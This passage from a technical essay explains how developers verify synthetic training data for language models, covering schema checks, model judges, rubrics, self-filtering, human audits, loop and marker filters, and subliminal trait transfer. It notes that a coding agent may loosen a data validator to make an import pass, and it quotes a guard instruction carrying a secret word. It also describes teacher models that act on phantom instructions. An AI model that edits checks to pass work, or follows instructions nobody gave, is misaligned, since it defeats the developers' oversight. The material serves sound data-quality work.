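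Tool calls can be checked against a schema, which lists the arguments a tool requires and the type of each. The schema for a seat-reservation tool might require a flight number as text and a row as a whole number. In the *K2-Horizon* pipeline that simulates workplace tools, the simulator first checks that the required arguments are present, that the agent hasn't invented extra ones, and that the types match. These checks catch a call with the row missing or written as "twelve".

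Schema checks and trial runs don't catch a valid call that reserves row 12 for a passenger who asked for row 21. To detect that error, a verifier has to check the state of the database afterwards. Schema checks and trial runs are still useful because broken calls are common in raw data. Meta removed about 30% of Llama 3's single-step tool examples because the call couldn't run or the format was wrong.

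### What "verified" meant in published datasets

*SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect, a company that coordinates computing power contributed by volunteers, had DeepSeek-R1 write 2 million responses and kept about 900,000 for supervised fine-tuning. The standard for checking responses varied by kind of task, and the company published the verifier and threshold for each.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Verifier | Threshold for keeping a response |
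|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 777,000 | math-verify | answer matches |
| Open-ended science and technology questions | 313,000 | judge model, with the most upvoted human answer | 90 out of 100 |
| Programming contests | 144,000 | unit tests | 90% of tests pass |
| Edits to real code | 70,000 | judge model, with the real edited file | 90 out of 100 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | comparison with the real output | exact match |

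The last of these is the most reliable, because running the program produces the reference and the answer has only one acceptable form. The threshold for programming-contest problems is loose, since a program that fails one test in ten counts as correct. A contest would reject that program, and the failed test may well be the unusual case that makes the problem hard. For 28% of the tasks, a judge model verified the answers instead of a mechanical check. Prime Intellect also released the rejected responses with their scores, so anyone who wants a stricter standard can apply one.

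The company limited each response to 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% of responses reached the limit, and most of those were wrong, so few correct answers were lost. But those answers were long, and losing them adds to the bias towards easier problems.

The larger collections also combine different kinds of checks. DeepSeek built 804,745 examples for the second round of supervised fine-tuning of DeepSeek-R1. For the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples, it sampled several responses per prompt from a partly trained version of the model and kept only the correct ones. It checked correctness with rules where it could, and used a judge model to compare the response with a reference for the rest. The set had 395,285 examples in mathematics and 211,129 in code, but only about 20,000 in science and logic combined. The other 177,812 were general examples, such as writing and translation, which mostly have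 no single answer to match.

About 753,000 mathematics records from OpenThoughts3 make up a third of the supervised fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 reasoning models. The team regenerated incomplete records and discarded any that were still unfinished, but *Olmo 3* describes no check of the answers. The Python records in the same mixture had to pass tests.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Every check so far tests only the result. A reasoning trace can reach the right result by accident, as in this one for the train question: "From 14:50 to 17:00 is 2 hours 20 minutes. The train arrives 5 minutes after that, so subtract 5. The journey takes 2 hours 15 minutes." Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel, so an answer checker accepts the response. Fine-tuning then trains the student on every token of the faulty trace.

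The formula for the kept set shows when this is likely to matter. If an attempt counts as correct only when its reasoning is valid, $f$ is the chance that an invalid attempt still reaches the right answer. That chance is tiny for an open question whose answer is a large number, but about 25% for a multiple-choice question with four options. If a teacher solves such a multiple-choice question with valid reasoning 2% of the time and guesses otherwise, only about 7.5% of its accepted answers have valid reasoning. Prime Intellect had a model rewrite the multiple-choice mathematics problems in SYNTHETIC-1 as open questions, which removes most of this risk. The risk remains for yes-or-no questions and problems with small whole-number answers.

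Mechanical checks can verify only parts of a model's reasoning. For some problems, Meta had Llama 3 combine written reasoning with Python code, and ran the code to eliminate invalid chains of reasoning. Meta trained reward models to find mistakes in the written steps, so checking those steps relies on a model's judgement rather than a mechanical test.

### When one session inherits another's label

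When agents delegate work, it is even harder to tell what a passed test confirms. *K2-Horizon* describes coding tasks in which a parent agent can hand part of the work to a child agent. The child starts a fresh session as either an investigator, which answers a question about the code, or an implementer, which makes one limited change. The child reports back, and the parent decides whether to use the report. The tests run once, on the final state of the repository, after the parent finishes.

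The pipeline stores parent and child sessions as separate training records. If a parent's work passes the tests, the pipeline labels the parent and each of its children "correct", without checking the children's work separately.

| Record | Tests passed | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent sessions | 618 | 290 | 908 |
| Child sessions, with the parent's label | 1,349 | 784 | 2,133 |

The inherited label can be wrong in either direction. If an investigator names the wrong file for refund handling but the parent finds the right one and completes the task, the mistaken investigation goes into the data as correct. An implementer's correct change can also get the worse label because the parent broke something else.

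Such a label may add little information, as an invented example shows. Suppose children do their part correctly 80% of the time. The parent succeeds in 75% of cases where the child was right and, by repairing the child's mistakes, in 50% of cases where the child was wrong. As a verifier of the child, the final test then has $t=0.75$ and $f=0.5$. The share of correct children rises from 80% before the check to only 86% among those labelled correct, and 67% of the children without that label were also correct. The label becomes less informative as the parent gets more careful about repairing mistakes.

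The label also affects the next check, the team's format validator, which allows five consecutive tool errors in a record labelled correct and three in any other. A child session whose parent succeeded therefore gets the looser limit whether or not its own work was correct. The report states that these are parent-level labels, and the collection is small, at 131.6 million tokens. A better check seems feasible, because the task writer had to divide each task into pieces that an agent could develop and test independently. Separate hidden tests for each piece would allow each implementer's work to be labelled separately. Investigators are harder to check because they produce written reports, and a model or a person would probably have to judge whether those are accurate.

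## Checking answers with other models and with people

Many requests, including most open questions and requests for summaries, have no answer that software can check by matching it to a known result or running code. For example, a tenant might write, "My landlord is keeping my deposit because of marks on the wall. What should I do?" A good reply would distinguish damage from ordinary wear, but a poor one could be just as fluent. To filter millions of such replies, developers rely on a model to judge them, and some also have people check a sample.

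### What the scores measure

A reward model gives each response a number. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses that a person or another model has ranked. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard method models the probability that the rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one response scores two points higher than another, the predicted probability that raters prefer it is 88%. The score therefore measures how much a response resembles those that raters preferred. Training uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 may not mean the same for a poem as for legal advice. This is a problem for a filter that applies one threshold to every prompt.

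An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to grade a response or choose the better of two. Its verdict can change with the choice of model or the wording of the prompt.

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt. Lambert describes rubrics that separate hard rules, which a response must satisfy, from softer principles such as clear writing. Other rubrics give each criterion a weight, with negative weights for common mistakes. A rubric for the tenant's question might give 5 points for distinguishing damage from wear, 5 for advising the tenant to request an itemised list of deductions, 3 for noting that the law varies by place, 1 for clarity, and −2 for suggesting that the tenant withhold rent. A clear reply that meets the first two criteria but doesn't note that the law varies, and that suggests withholding rent, scores 9 out of 14. The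 total measures how well a response meets the criteria the rubric's author thought of, and a judge usually still has to decide whether it meets each one.

Developers can also draw several responses from one model and keep the most common answer. This measures how consistent the model is, which is useful only if its most common answer is usually right. If a model choosing between one right and one wrong answer is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 samples is right 79% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 21% of the time. In the system that *VeriHarness* (2026) describes for checking long agent tasks, the verifier therefore tests claims against the source files even when all the samples agree on them.

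The argument for filtering data with a model judge depends on three assumptions: judging an answer is easier than writing one, the judge's mistakes are independent of the generating model's, and the judge's score reflects what users need. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

### Whether judging is easier than writing

A model may be unable to name a country's capital but still recognise the right name when shown it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, call this difference the generation-verification gap and distinguish three kinds. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it. A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding it. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can recognise great prose but can't write it.

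They studied the factual kind by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models trained on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the models to state each fact, to confirm the true version and to reject a false one. The models consistently learned to verify facts before they learned to state them, and at some stages they verified facts well above chance but almost never stated them correctly. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly.

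This supports the premise, but the same study found two limits. Models retrained on a changed fact stated the new answer but still accepted the old one. A judge in this state would accept both Dodoma and Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, and would do no better than chance at telling the current answer from the outdated one.

The other limit is obscure facts. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least documented facts, the models could neither give nor verify the answer. A judge therefore helps most with facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not often enough to recall.

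Davidson and colleagues also define the gap for a model that checks its own answers, as its accuracy at checking minus its accuracy at writing. With $p$ again the chance of a correct answer, and $t$ and $f$ the rates of accepting right and wrong ones, the gap is

$$\Delta = pt + (1-p)(1-f) - p = (1-p)(1-f) - p(1-t)$$

The gap is the percentage of all answers that are wrong and rejected minus the percentage that are right and rejected. A model that is right 60% of the time, accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 70% of its wrong ones has a gap of 22 points. A model that accepts every answer has a gap of zero.

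The experiments used altered facts as false statements, rather than the models' own mistakes. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject, because a model that wrote "London" as the capital of France presumably assigned that answer a high probability. The results therefore show that models recognise facts they can't recall, but not that they recognise their own errors.

### Whether the judge makes different mistakes

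Suppose a writer is wrong 20% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Then 2.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, by the formula for the kept set in the previous section. If half of the writer's errors are errors the judge would also make, and the judge accepts all of those and still accepts 10% of the rest, the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 13%.

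Asking the same judge again doesn't help, because it accepts the errors it shares with the generator every time. If the pipeline requires three favourable verdicts, and the judge's other errors vary at random between calls, the extra calls reject more correct answers, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises slightly, to 15%.

Good evidence shows that model judges favour their own answers, though some early measurements overstated the effect. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and might equally prefer another model's wrong answer. After the researchers allowed for this, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but those examples accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

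The preference also extends to similar models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured models that behaved like them or came from the same family. The preference for the same family appeared even when judges graded against a rubric. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of a response and the judge's own post-training data influence the bias. A judge from a different company may therefore be less independent than it seems if both companies trained their models on text from the same teacher model.

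Many developers and researchers still take the sensible precaution of choosing a judge from another family. *HandsOnAid* (2026), an evaluation of a first-aid assistant based on Google's Gemma, used judges from four other companies and excluded Google's Gemini. It also mixed in 45 control answers, six of which contained a deliberately dangerous instruction. All four judges scored every control within the expected range and caught all six dangerous instructions. On the real answers, any two judges gave the same score only 53% to 64% of the time, but they were within one point of each other at least 92% of the time. The controls show that the judges can catch gross failures. But if a data filter kept only answers above a fixed score, the choice of judge would still determine whether many answers near the threshold passed.

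Using a judge from another model family may also limit the traits it passes on to the student model during reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students picked up a trait from the judge's scores when the judge and the student were the same model, but the average effect was close to zero when the judge came from another family.

Even models from different families can agree on a wrong label. *FutureBench* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to recheck labels from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the test's false passages. The paper acknowledges that the recheck measures only agreement between models, because no person decided which labels were right.

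A pipeline can also make a judge more independent by changing the information it receives. In *K2-Horizon*, a second model reviews each finished science task without any of the context of the agent that wrote it, because that agent is a poor judge of its own task. In the science dialogues, Qwen3.5-397B plays both student and teacher, but only the teacher receives the reference answer, which can help it correct a mistake it might otherwise share. There is less separation in the team's simulated research community, where Kimi K3 plays both the researchers and the referee that decides whether each paper derives its answer properly. Software checks the answers first, so shared mistakes are a risk mainly in judging the derivations.

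### Whether the score tracks what users need

Even an independent judge can reward the wrong qualities. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists known influences on judges, including the order, length and sentiment of the responses. Such biases matter more when a pipeline picks one response from many. A slight preference for length has little effect on a filter that rejects only terrible answers, but it could mean that a pipeline keeping the best of 16 good replies to the tenant usually chooses one of the longest.

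Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than preference data from models. Noise averages out over a large dataset, but bias does not, and the trained model can learn it.

Judges agree with people more often on some questions than on others. For *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for analysing data over time, people labelled 300 outputs that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had also scored. They agreed with the judge 94.5% of the time on whether an output covered the key points and 98.4% on whether its claims were faithful to the evidence, but only 76.0% on its quality. For the tenant's question, a judge is probably reliable on whether a reply mentions an itemised list, and less reliable on whether the advice is good. Rubrics help by replacing part of that broader judgement with specific questions, but the scores miss anything the rubric omits.

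### Nemotron-4 340B and the trained judge

NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, released in 2024, was an early large open-weight model whose developers relied heavily on model judges. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), over 98% of the data for supervised fine-tuning and preference training was synthetic. The developers used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for fine-tuning and half for reward-model and preference training.

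To make the reward model, the developers replaced the base model's final layer with one that predicts five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The overall score is a weighted sum of these ratings. The developers found that this design separated helpfulness from length better than training on ranked pairs did. The pipeline scored each synthetic dialogue and discarded those below a set threshold, which has a clearer meaning when the model predicts ratings on a fixed scale.

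The threshold probably didn't affect all prompts equally. When the developers scored one model's responses, those to synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average than those to real users' prompts. They concluded that the real prompts were harder. Applying the same threshold to both sets would therefore remove a larger share of the responses to real, difficult prompts.

For preference data, the developers used reference answers or rules where they could. Elsewhere, they asked an LLM judge to compare each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time, and kept the pair only if the judge chose the same response both times. This removes pairs where the judge picks whichever response comes first. But if the judge chooses at random, half of those pairs would still get through.

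The team later switched to the reward model for these comparisons. When two responses were hard to tell apart, it chose the better one 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the LLM judge, barely better than chance. These results are from 2024, and general models have since become much better judges. Lambert now thinks developers rarely need a specialised judge unless the task depends on private data.

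The report also shows that wrong reference answers can make a judge's scores inaccurate. The developers found that 13 of the 30 reference answers for reasoning, mathematics and coding in MT-Bench, a benchmark graded by a model, were wrong. After they corrected the answers, models scored an average of about 0.8 points lower on the ten-point scale.

### A model that filters its own answers

A developer of the strongest available model can't use a better one as the judge. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model can improve by training on its own answers after filtering them itself. They took 53,125 mathematics questions, 26,041 science questions and 9,168 coding questions from OpenThoughts, and discarded the answers. They then applied this procedure to Qwen3 models of three sizes:

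1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
2. It reads each solution without the question, guesses what the question was, and compares its guess with the original. This catches solutions to the wrong problem.
3. It looks for errors in facts, arithmetic or logic.
4. It judges whether the solution is complete and correct.
5. It repeats each of these three checks five times. A solution has to pass all 15 verdicts, and the first one to do so for each question becomes a training example.

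The filter is strict. If each verdict on a correct solution had an independent 95% chance of being favourable, only 46% of correct solutions would pass all 15 checks. Writing eight solutions makes this loss tolerable.

The table shows the average gain in percentage points on two test benchmarks in each subject. The paper's abstract gives a gain of 16.7 points in mathematics for the 4B model, but this is the sum of the gains on two benchmarks.

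| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.2 | +4.4 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.6 | +2.7 | +5.0 |

Scores rose throughout, but some gains may not reflect better reasoning. Most of the smallest model's gain in science came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, where its score rose from 16.7% to 26.4%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model may mainly have learned to finish its answers in the required format.

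Filtering had the clearest benefit in coding, where training the 4B model on its unfiltered solutions lowered its average score by 1.6 points, while training on solutions that passed the full filter raised it by 4.2. In mathematics, unfiltered solutions gave a gain of about 2.4 points. The headline gain of 8.4 points was much larger than the gains from the other nine combinations of solution count and filter strength, which ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 points. With eight solutions, increasing the repetitions from three to five doubled the gain. Part of that increase may be due to chance, since one of the two benchmarks, AIME 2026, has only 30 problems.

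Lee and Liang also compared the three-part filter with a simple prompt asking whether the solution was correct. With eight solutions and five repetitions, the simple prompt gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, compared with 8.4 for the full filter. They conclude that the structure of the checks matters. That is plausible, but the full filter makes 20 calls per solution and the simple prompt makes five, so the extra calls could explain some of the advantage.

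Keeping every accepted solution instead of only the first one for each question reduced the gain from 8.4 to 4.9 points. One likely reason is that keeping them all skews the data towards easy questions, as it usually does.

The same filter can also choose between solutions while the model is in use, but this takes up to 168 calls per problem. The trained models needed only one call and did better in five of six mathematics comparisons. Training can therefore make up for the computation used by a very demanding filter if people use the model enough.

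### Revising answers instead of rejecting them

Rejection sampling can only choose among the responses a model writes, which is inefficient when a good response has to meet many criteria. If a response has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria, only 12% of responses will meet all 20. The average response fails two, so repairing it may be easier than sampling until one meets them all.

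Anthropic's Constitutional AI was an early large-scale use of this approach. As Lambert recounts, a model repeatedly revised its response to fit principles that people had written, and the final version became training data.

The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a more elaborate version. For each request, the system builds a checklist from a pool of criteria such as correctness, completeness and safety. It also selects the teacher model that does best on the request. The teacher and the model under development both write candidate answers, and an evaluation model compares these against the checklist and identifies errors and missing steps. The model under development then revises its answer, and the process repeats.

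After several revisions, the original reasoning trace may no longer lead to the final answer, so the developers trained another model to write a new trace. This model takes the request and the final answer, writes a short summary of the reasoning, and expands it into a full trace. The final answer is better than the first draft, but the new trace is an explanation written afterwards and doesn't include the search that produced the answer. The student model could learn to write convincing justifications for answers it reached in some other way.

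Adding this method to the second stage of fine-tuning raised the model's score on Arena-Hard v2 by 16% without reducing its reasoning ability. Arena-Hard tests responses to open-ended requests and also uses a model as the judge, so the gain may partly reflect a bias common to the two judge models. The developers also say the method produces significantly better training examples than rejection sampling, but they publish no figures to support this. A fair test would give both methods the same number of model calls and have people compare the results.

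### What a human audit can establish

People can estimate how many examples in a large dataset are bad by reading a random sample, as Wang and colleagues did for Self-Instruct. *Soro* (Liashkov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit of training data for a chatbot in Tajik, a language with little text online. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples from textbook passages and other sources. Native speakers then reviewed several hundred, sampled in proportion to each subject's share of the data. They checked whether each example was factually correct, read naturally in Tajik, suited a teacher's style, and was free of invented material and traces of other languages. Human reviewers are useful for judging whether the Tajik reads naturally, because model judges have probably seen little of the language.

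The reviewers corrected or removed the faulty examples they found, but they checked only about 1% of the dataset, so the audit is mainly useful for estimating the error rate in the rest. Liashkov and colleagues report only a "low defect rate", without the figure or the exact sample size, so readers can't tell how many bad examples remain.

The precision of such an estimate is easy to calculate. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ randomly chosen examples is faulty, the Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the true rate, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

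$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table applies this to an imagined audit of 300 examples from a dataset of 40,000.

| Faulty examples found in 300 | Plausible error rate | Faulty examples in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 1.3% | up to about 500 |
| 6 (2%) | 0.9% to 4.3% | about 370 to 1,700 |
| 15 (5%) | 3.1% to 8.1% | about 1,200 to 3,200 |
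| 30 (10%) | 7.1% to 13.9% | about 2,800 to 5,600 |

A few hundred examples can distinguish a dataset with 2% errors from one with 10%, but not reliably from one with 4%. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many examples. The size of the full dataset hardly matters, so 300 examples would give almost as precise an estimate for 40 million records as for 40,000.

An audit estimates the error rate much less precisely for individual parts of a dataset than for the whole. If the 300 examples cover ten subjects equally and the reviewers find one fault among the 30 in history, the plausible error rate for history runs from 0.6% to 17%. A developer who suspects problems in a particular subject should take a larger sample from it.

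These ranges assume that the reviewers are always right. Suppose they notice 80% of the faulty examples and wrongly mark 2% of the good ones. If 1% of the data is faulty, they will report 2.8% on average, and a larger sample will narrow the range around 2.8% without moving it closer to 1%. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), three people labelled whether responses treated invented things as real. Their agreement was 0.586 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667. When two people review the same examples, their labels show how much they disagree but not which of them is right.

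Audits are most useful in combination with a model judge. Auditing a sample of accepted examples shows how many errors the judge missed, and auditing a sample of rejected ones shows how much good data it wrongly rejected. Developers can also send people the cases that are hard for models and leave most of the rest to models, an approach that Lambert reports gave the best results in recent studies of preference data.

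## Malformed records, loops and habits copied from the teacher

A record with a correct answer can still be a harmful training example, because SFT trains the student on every token of the response. Suppose an agent books the right flight and passes the database check, but along the way it calls a tool the record doesn't list, runs the same search forty times and refers to itself as ChatGPT. A student trained on this record learns those habits as well as how to book the flight.

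The *K2-Horizon* team found this problem in its own early models. Its mid-training sources contain 13.8 million examples with tools and 747,000 different tool definitions, and at first the team checked very little of this data. Some records used tools they never declared or called them by the wrong names, and some schemas were misleading about which arguments a tool accepts. The models from those runs often invented tool calls. This is to be expected, because the list of tools at the start of such records doesn't reliably match the calls that follow.

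The team responded by extending process_entry, a function it had written to check the format of an earlier model's data. Every conversational example must now pass it before mid-training or post-training. This table shows the team's actual checks with invented faults.

| Check | Example of a fault | What a student could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Order of turns | a tool call with no result after it | to carry on as if it had seen a result |
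| Declared tools | a call to "find_flights" when the record lists "search_flights" | to call tools that don't exist |
| Schemas | a seat reservation with an argument the tool doesn't have | to make up arguments |
| Loops | the same search forty times | to repeat an action that has failed |
| Leftover markers | a tool call in another model's format | to write calls that the software can't read |
| Identity | "I am ChatGPT" | to give the wrong name |

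### Tools the student can't see properly

An agent also has to learn to recover from mistakes, so rejecting every invalid call would remove some useful records. For some sources, process_entry therefore accepts a record with an invalid call if the environment reported the error, the agent then tried something different, no more than three errors occurred in a row, and the agent's final use of tools worked. The student trains on the invalid call as well as the correction, unless the developers leave that call out of the loss.

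A tool call can match its schema and still mislead the student if the student's prompt omits part of that schema. To save tokens, the *K2-Horizon* team converted tool definitions from JSON to more compact formats, but an early version of the converter lost information. For one airline tool, it left out a separate definition containing the field names for passenger details, so the model sometimes wrote "date_of_birth" where the tool required "dob". Fixing this bug raised accuracy on a benchmark of single tool calls from 74.65% to 76.98%. In training data, the same bug would make even correct calls harmful, because they would teach the student to guess field names that aren't in its prompt. The team therefore renders each example in its final training format as part of the check.

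### Why the check doesn't repair records

The *K2-Horizon* team doesn't let software rename "find_flights" to "search_flights" and keep the record, because a silent repair hides a broken generator from the person responsible for it. The generator might also be using the wrong arguments or dropping results, and a sudden rise in rejections would alert its owner. The function does make small changes that don't affect meaning, such as moving the list of tools into the system message, but it never edits the visible replies.

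Strict rejection can discard many usable examples. When the team imported 96,050 examples from one of NVIDIA's public coding datasets, a general converter produced nothing that passed. A coding agent then wrote a converter for that dataset, which recovered 86,842 of them. With another NVIDIA dataset, a custom converter raised the share that passed from 58.8% to nearly all. These converters also repair data, but they do so in separate code with its own tests. They may rearrange existing content but not invent a missing question, answer or reasoning trace.

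A coding agent told to import a dataset can take the easier option of loosening the check. process_entry therefore opens with an instruction to agents not to change the rules unless the user types the secret word "ALOHOMORA". People change the rules only after measuring a new rule on the whole corpus and reading samples of what it rejects. The team also tests every change on a collection of bad records that earlier versions missed and good records that look suspicious.

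### A stuck agent and a patient one

Teacher models sometimes fall into loops when they generate data at scale. In the simple cases, they repeat a sentence many times, copy a block of reasoning from turn to turn, or keep issuing the same tool call. In one of the worst records in the *K2-Horizon* data, an agent's terminal had hung, and the agent issued the same 111-character command, which did nothing, 819 times over 1,241 turns. Checks on individual turns missed this loop because the agent wrote fresh reasoning each time, so each turn looked like a sensible decision to wait longer.

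Repeating a command is sometimes right. Suppose another agent starts an hour-long test suite and checks its progress every minute. It repeats the same command, with reasoning much like the stuck agent's, but the terminal shows 412 finished tests, then 598, then 760. The team therefore checked the observations instead of the actions, and rejected a record if the observations never changed. A record of an agent waiting for a program that prints nothing until it finishes should also pass, provided that the result eventually appears. A hung terminal that displays the time might get past a simple version of this check, because every observation would differ slightly.

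Besides wasting tokens, training on the stuck record makes the student more likely to stay in a loop once it has entered one. After 500 repetitions of a command, the best prediction of the next command is the same one again, so the student learns to keep repeating it.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a 31.6-billion-parameter model from the same family as Nemotron 3 Ultra, describes a different filter. It removes reasoning traces in which short runs of words recur too often, either within a sliding window or across the whole trajectory. This takes little compute and catches most simple loops, but it would probably miss the stuck terminal, because the reasoning was new each time. It could also remove a legitimate proof that works through twenty similar cases. The *K2-Horizon* team takes care not to penalise length itself.

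Filtering the data doesn't prevent every loop. The team's models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters still tended to repeat themselves after extensive training on long tasks, so the team added a short final training stage using preference pairs built from the models' own loops.

### Leftover markers, wrong names and a phantom instruction

Generated text often contains traces of the software or model that produced it. Each family of models has its own markers for turns and tool calls. If another family's markers appear in a reply, the student may learn to write markers that its own software won't recognise. *K2-Horizon* matches markers by their general shape because converters insert spaces, double the brackets or replace characters with web codes.

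Many of the open-weight models that generate the data also call themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning, presumably because their own training data included text from or about those models. Some public datasets have system prompts that name the model that generated the data. The identity check ignores user messages, so it doesn't reject a record just because a user asks about ChatGPT.

In records from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model often refers to a "desired oververbosity" level, such as 5, even though nothing in the record sets one. This occurred in 9.2% of examples in one snapshot of the team's synthetic data. The two models come from different companies, so the phrase probably reached both from a common source, perhaps a third model's hidden instructions.

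A student trained on these examples would learn to assign itself a verbosity level and write to fit it. A user who wanted a full explanation might get three sentences because the model had assigned itself a level of 2. The student could also learn more generally to act on instructions that nobody gave, which would be worse in an agent that can delete files or spend money. Checking the final answer would not reveal the problem, since an answer of moderate length is usually fine. The team now rejects any reply that refers to an instruction found nowhere else in the record.

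Pipelines can also create phantom instructions. In the research conversations described earlier, software sent the teacher messages telling it to continue, and the team later deleted those messages. If the teacher mentioned one of them in its reply, the finished record would refer to something the student can't see.

### What a filter for political phrases can catch

A teacher's answers can also pass its values to the student. NVIDIA's internal audits found that some teachers occasionally wrote reasoning and answers that aligned with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the developers removed every trajectory that matched patterns such as "our nation", "our party" and "our values".

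This filter catches teacher outputs written as if by a member of a party or nation, probably the most embarrassing case. It needs no judge model, and anyone can inspect its rules. But it will also remove some harmless text. "Our values" is a standard heading on company websites, so a request for a page about a family bakery could easily trigger it. A history answer that quotes a party slogan to criticise it could also trigger the filter.

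The filter can't catch a slanted answer that avoids the listed phrases, or one that leaves out an important fact. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), from the open-model developer Nous Research, indicates how often some potential teachers give such answers. The company wrote 803 prompts on subjects such as surveillance and freedom of expression, and listed two to four facts that each answer should contain. A judge model recorded which facts each answer stated, missed or contradicted, and whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. Quoting the official line to identify it didn't count as adopting it.

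| Model | Score for facts, 0 to 5 | Answers adopting the state's account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.39 | 16% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.22 | 0.6% |

A low score for facts can reflect missing knowledge as well as bias. In either case, a phrase filter can't catch a missing fact, because there is no text to match. Nemotron 3 Ultra's low rate doesn't show that phrase filters work, because NVIDIA trained its own base model and the test can't separate the effect of filtering from other factors.

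### Subliminal learning

Content filters assume that an unwanted trait leaves some sign in the text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from teacher to student without any such sign, and called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, set out the basic experiment:

1. A system prompt tells a model that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
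2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "192, 437, 362, 144, 711".
3. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never sees the system prompt.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

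The student often names owls, even though its training data contained only numbers. The same effect appeared in the original study when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers.

The most detailed explanation comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They compared the teacher's internal activations $h$ on each prompt $x$ with the trait prompt $s_{\text{trait}}$ and with a neutral one, and averaged the difference:

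$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

The result is a steering vector, a direction that changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the activations. Adding the vector for cats makes the model name cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student with the same starting weights can match those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference. For four of the 16 animals they tested, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student, as this account predicts.

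This explains why the teacher and student normally have to share a base model. The same list of numbers is linked to different directions in a model with different weights. In the original study, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues found that applying OLMo 3's version of a trait vector made OLMo 3 worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen teacher with that trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar explanation for judges' scores, since the same preference is linked to different strings of text in judges built on different models. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between some different base models.

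### How strong the effect is

The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank sets how many directions the addition can change. Feng and colleagues found that a student trained with rank 1 on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained on the same lists by full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights.

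Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded from similar results in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile and depends on LoRA. Two later findings are evidence against the dependence on LoRA. First, Nief, Fu and colleagues used one learning rate for all ranks, which was much too low for the smallest ranks, and the pattern they reported disappeared when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank. Second, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly once the student had 500,000 different lists. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective than adding new lists. Feng and colleagues' figures are closer to upper limits than typical values, because they report results at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case.

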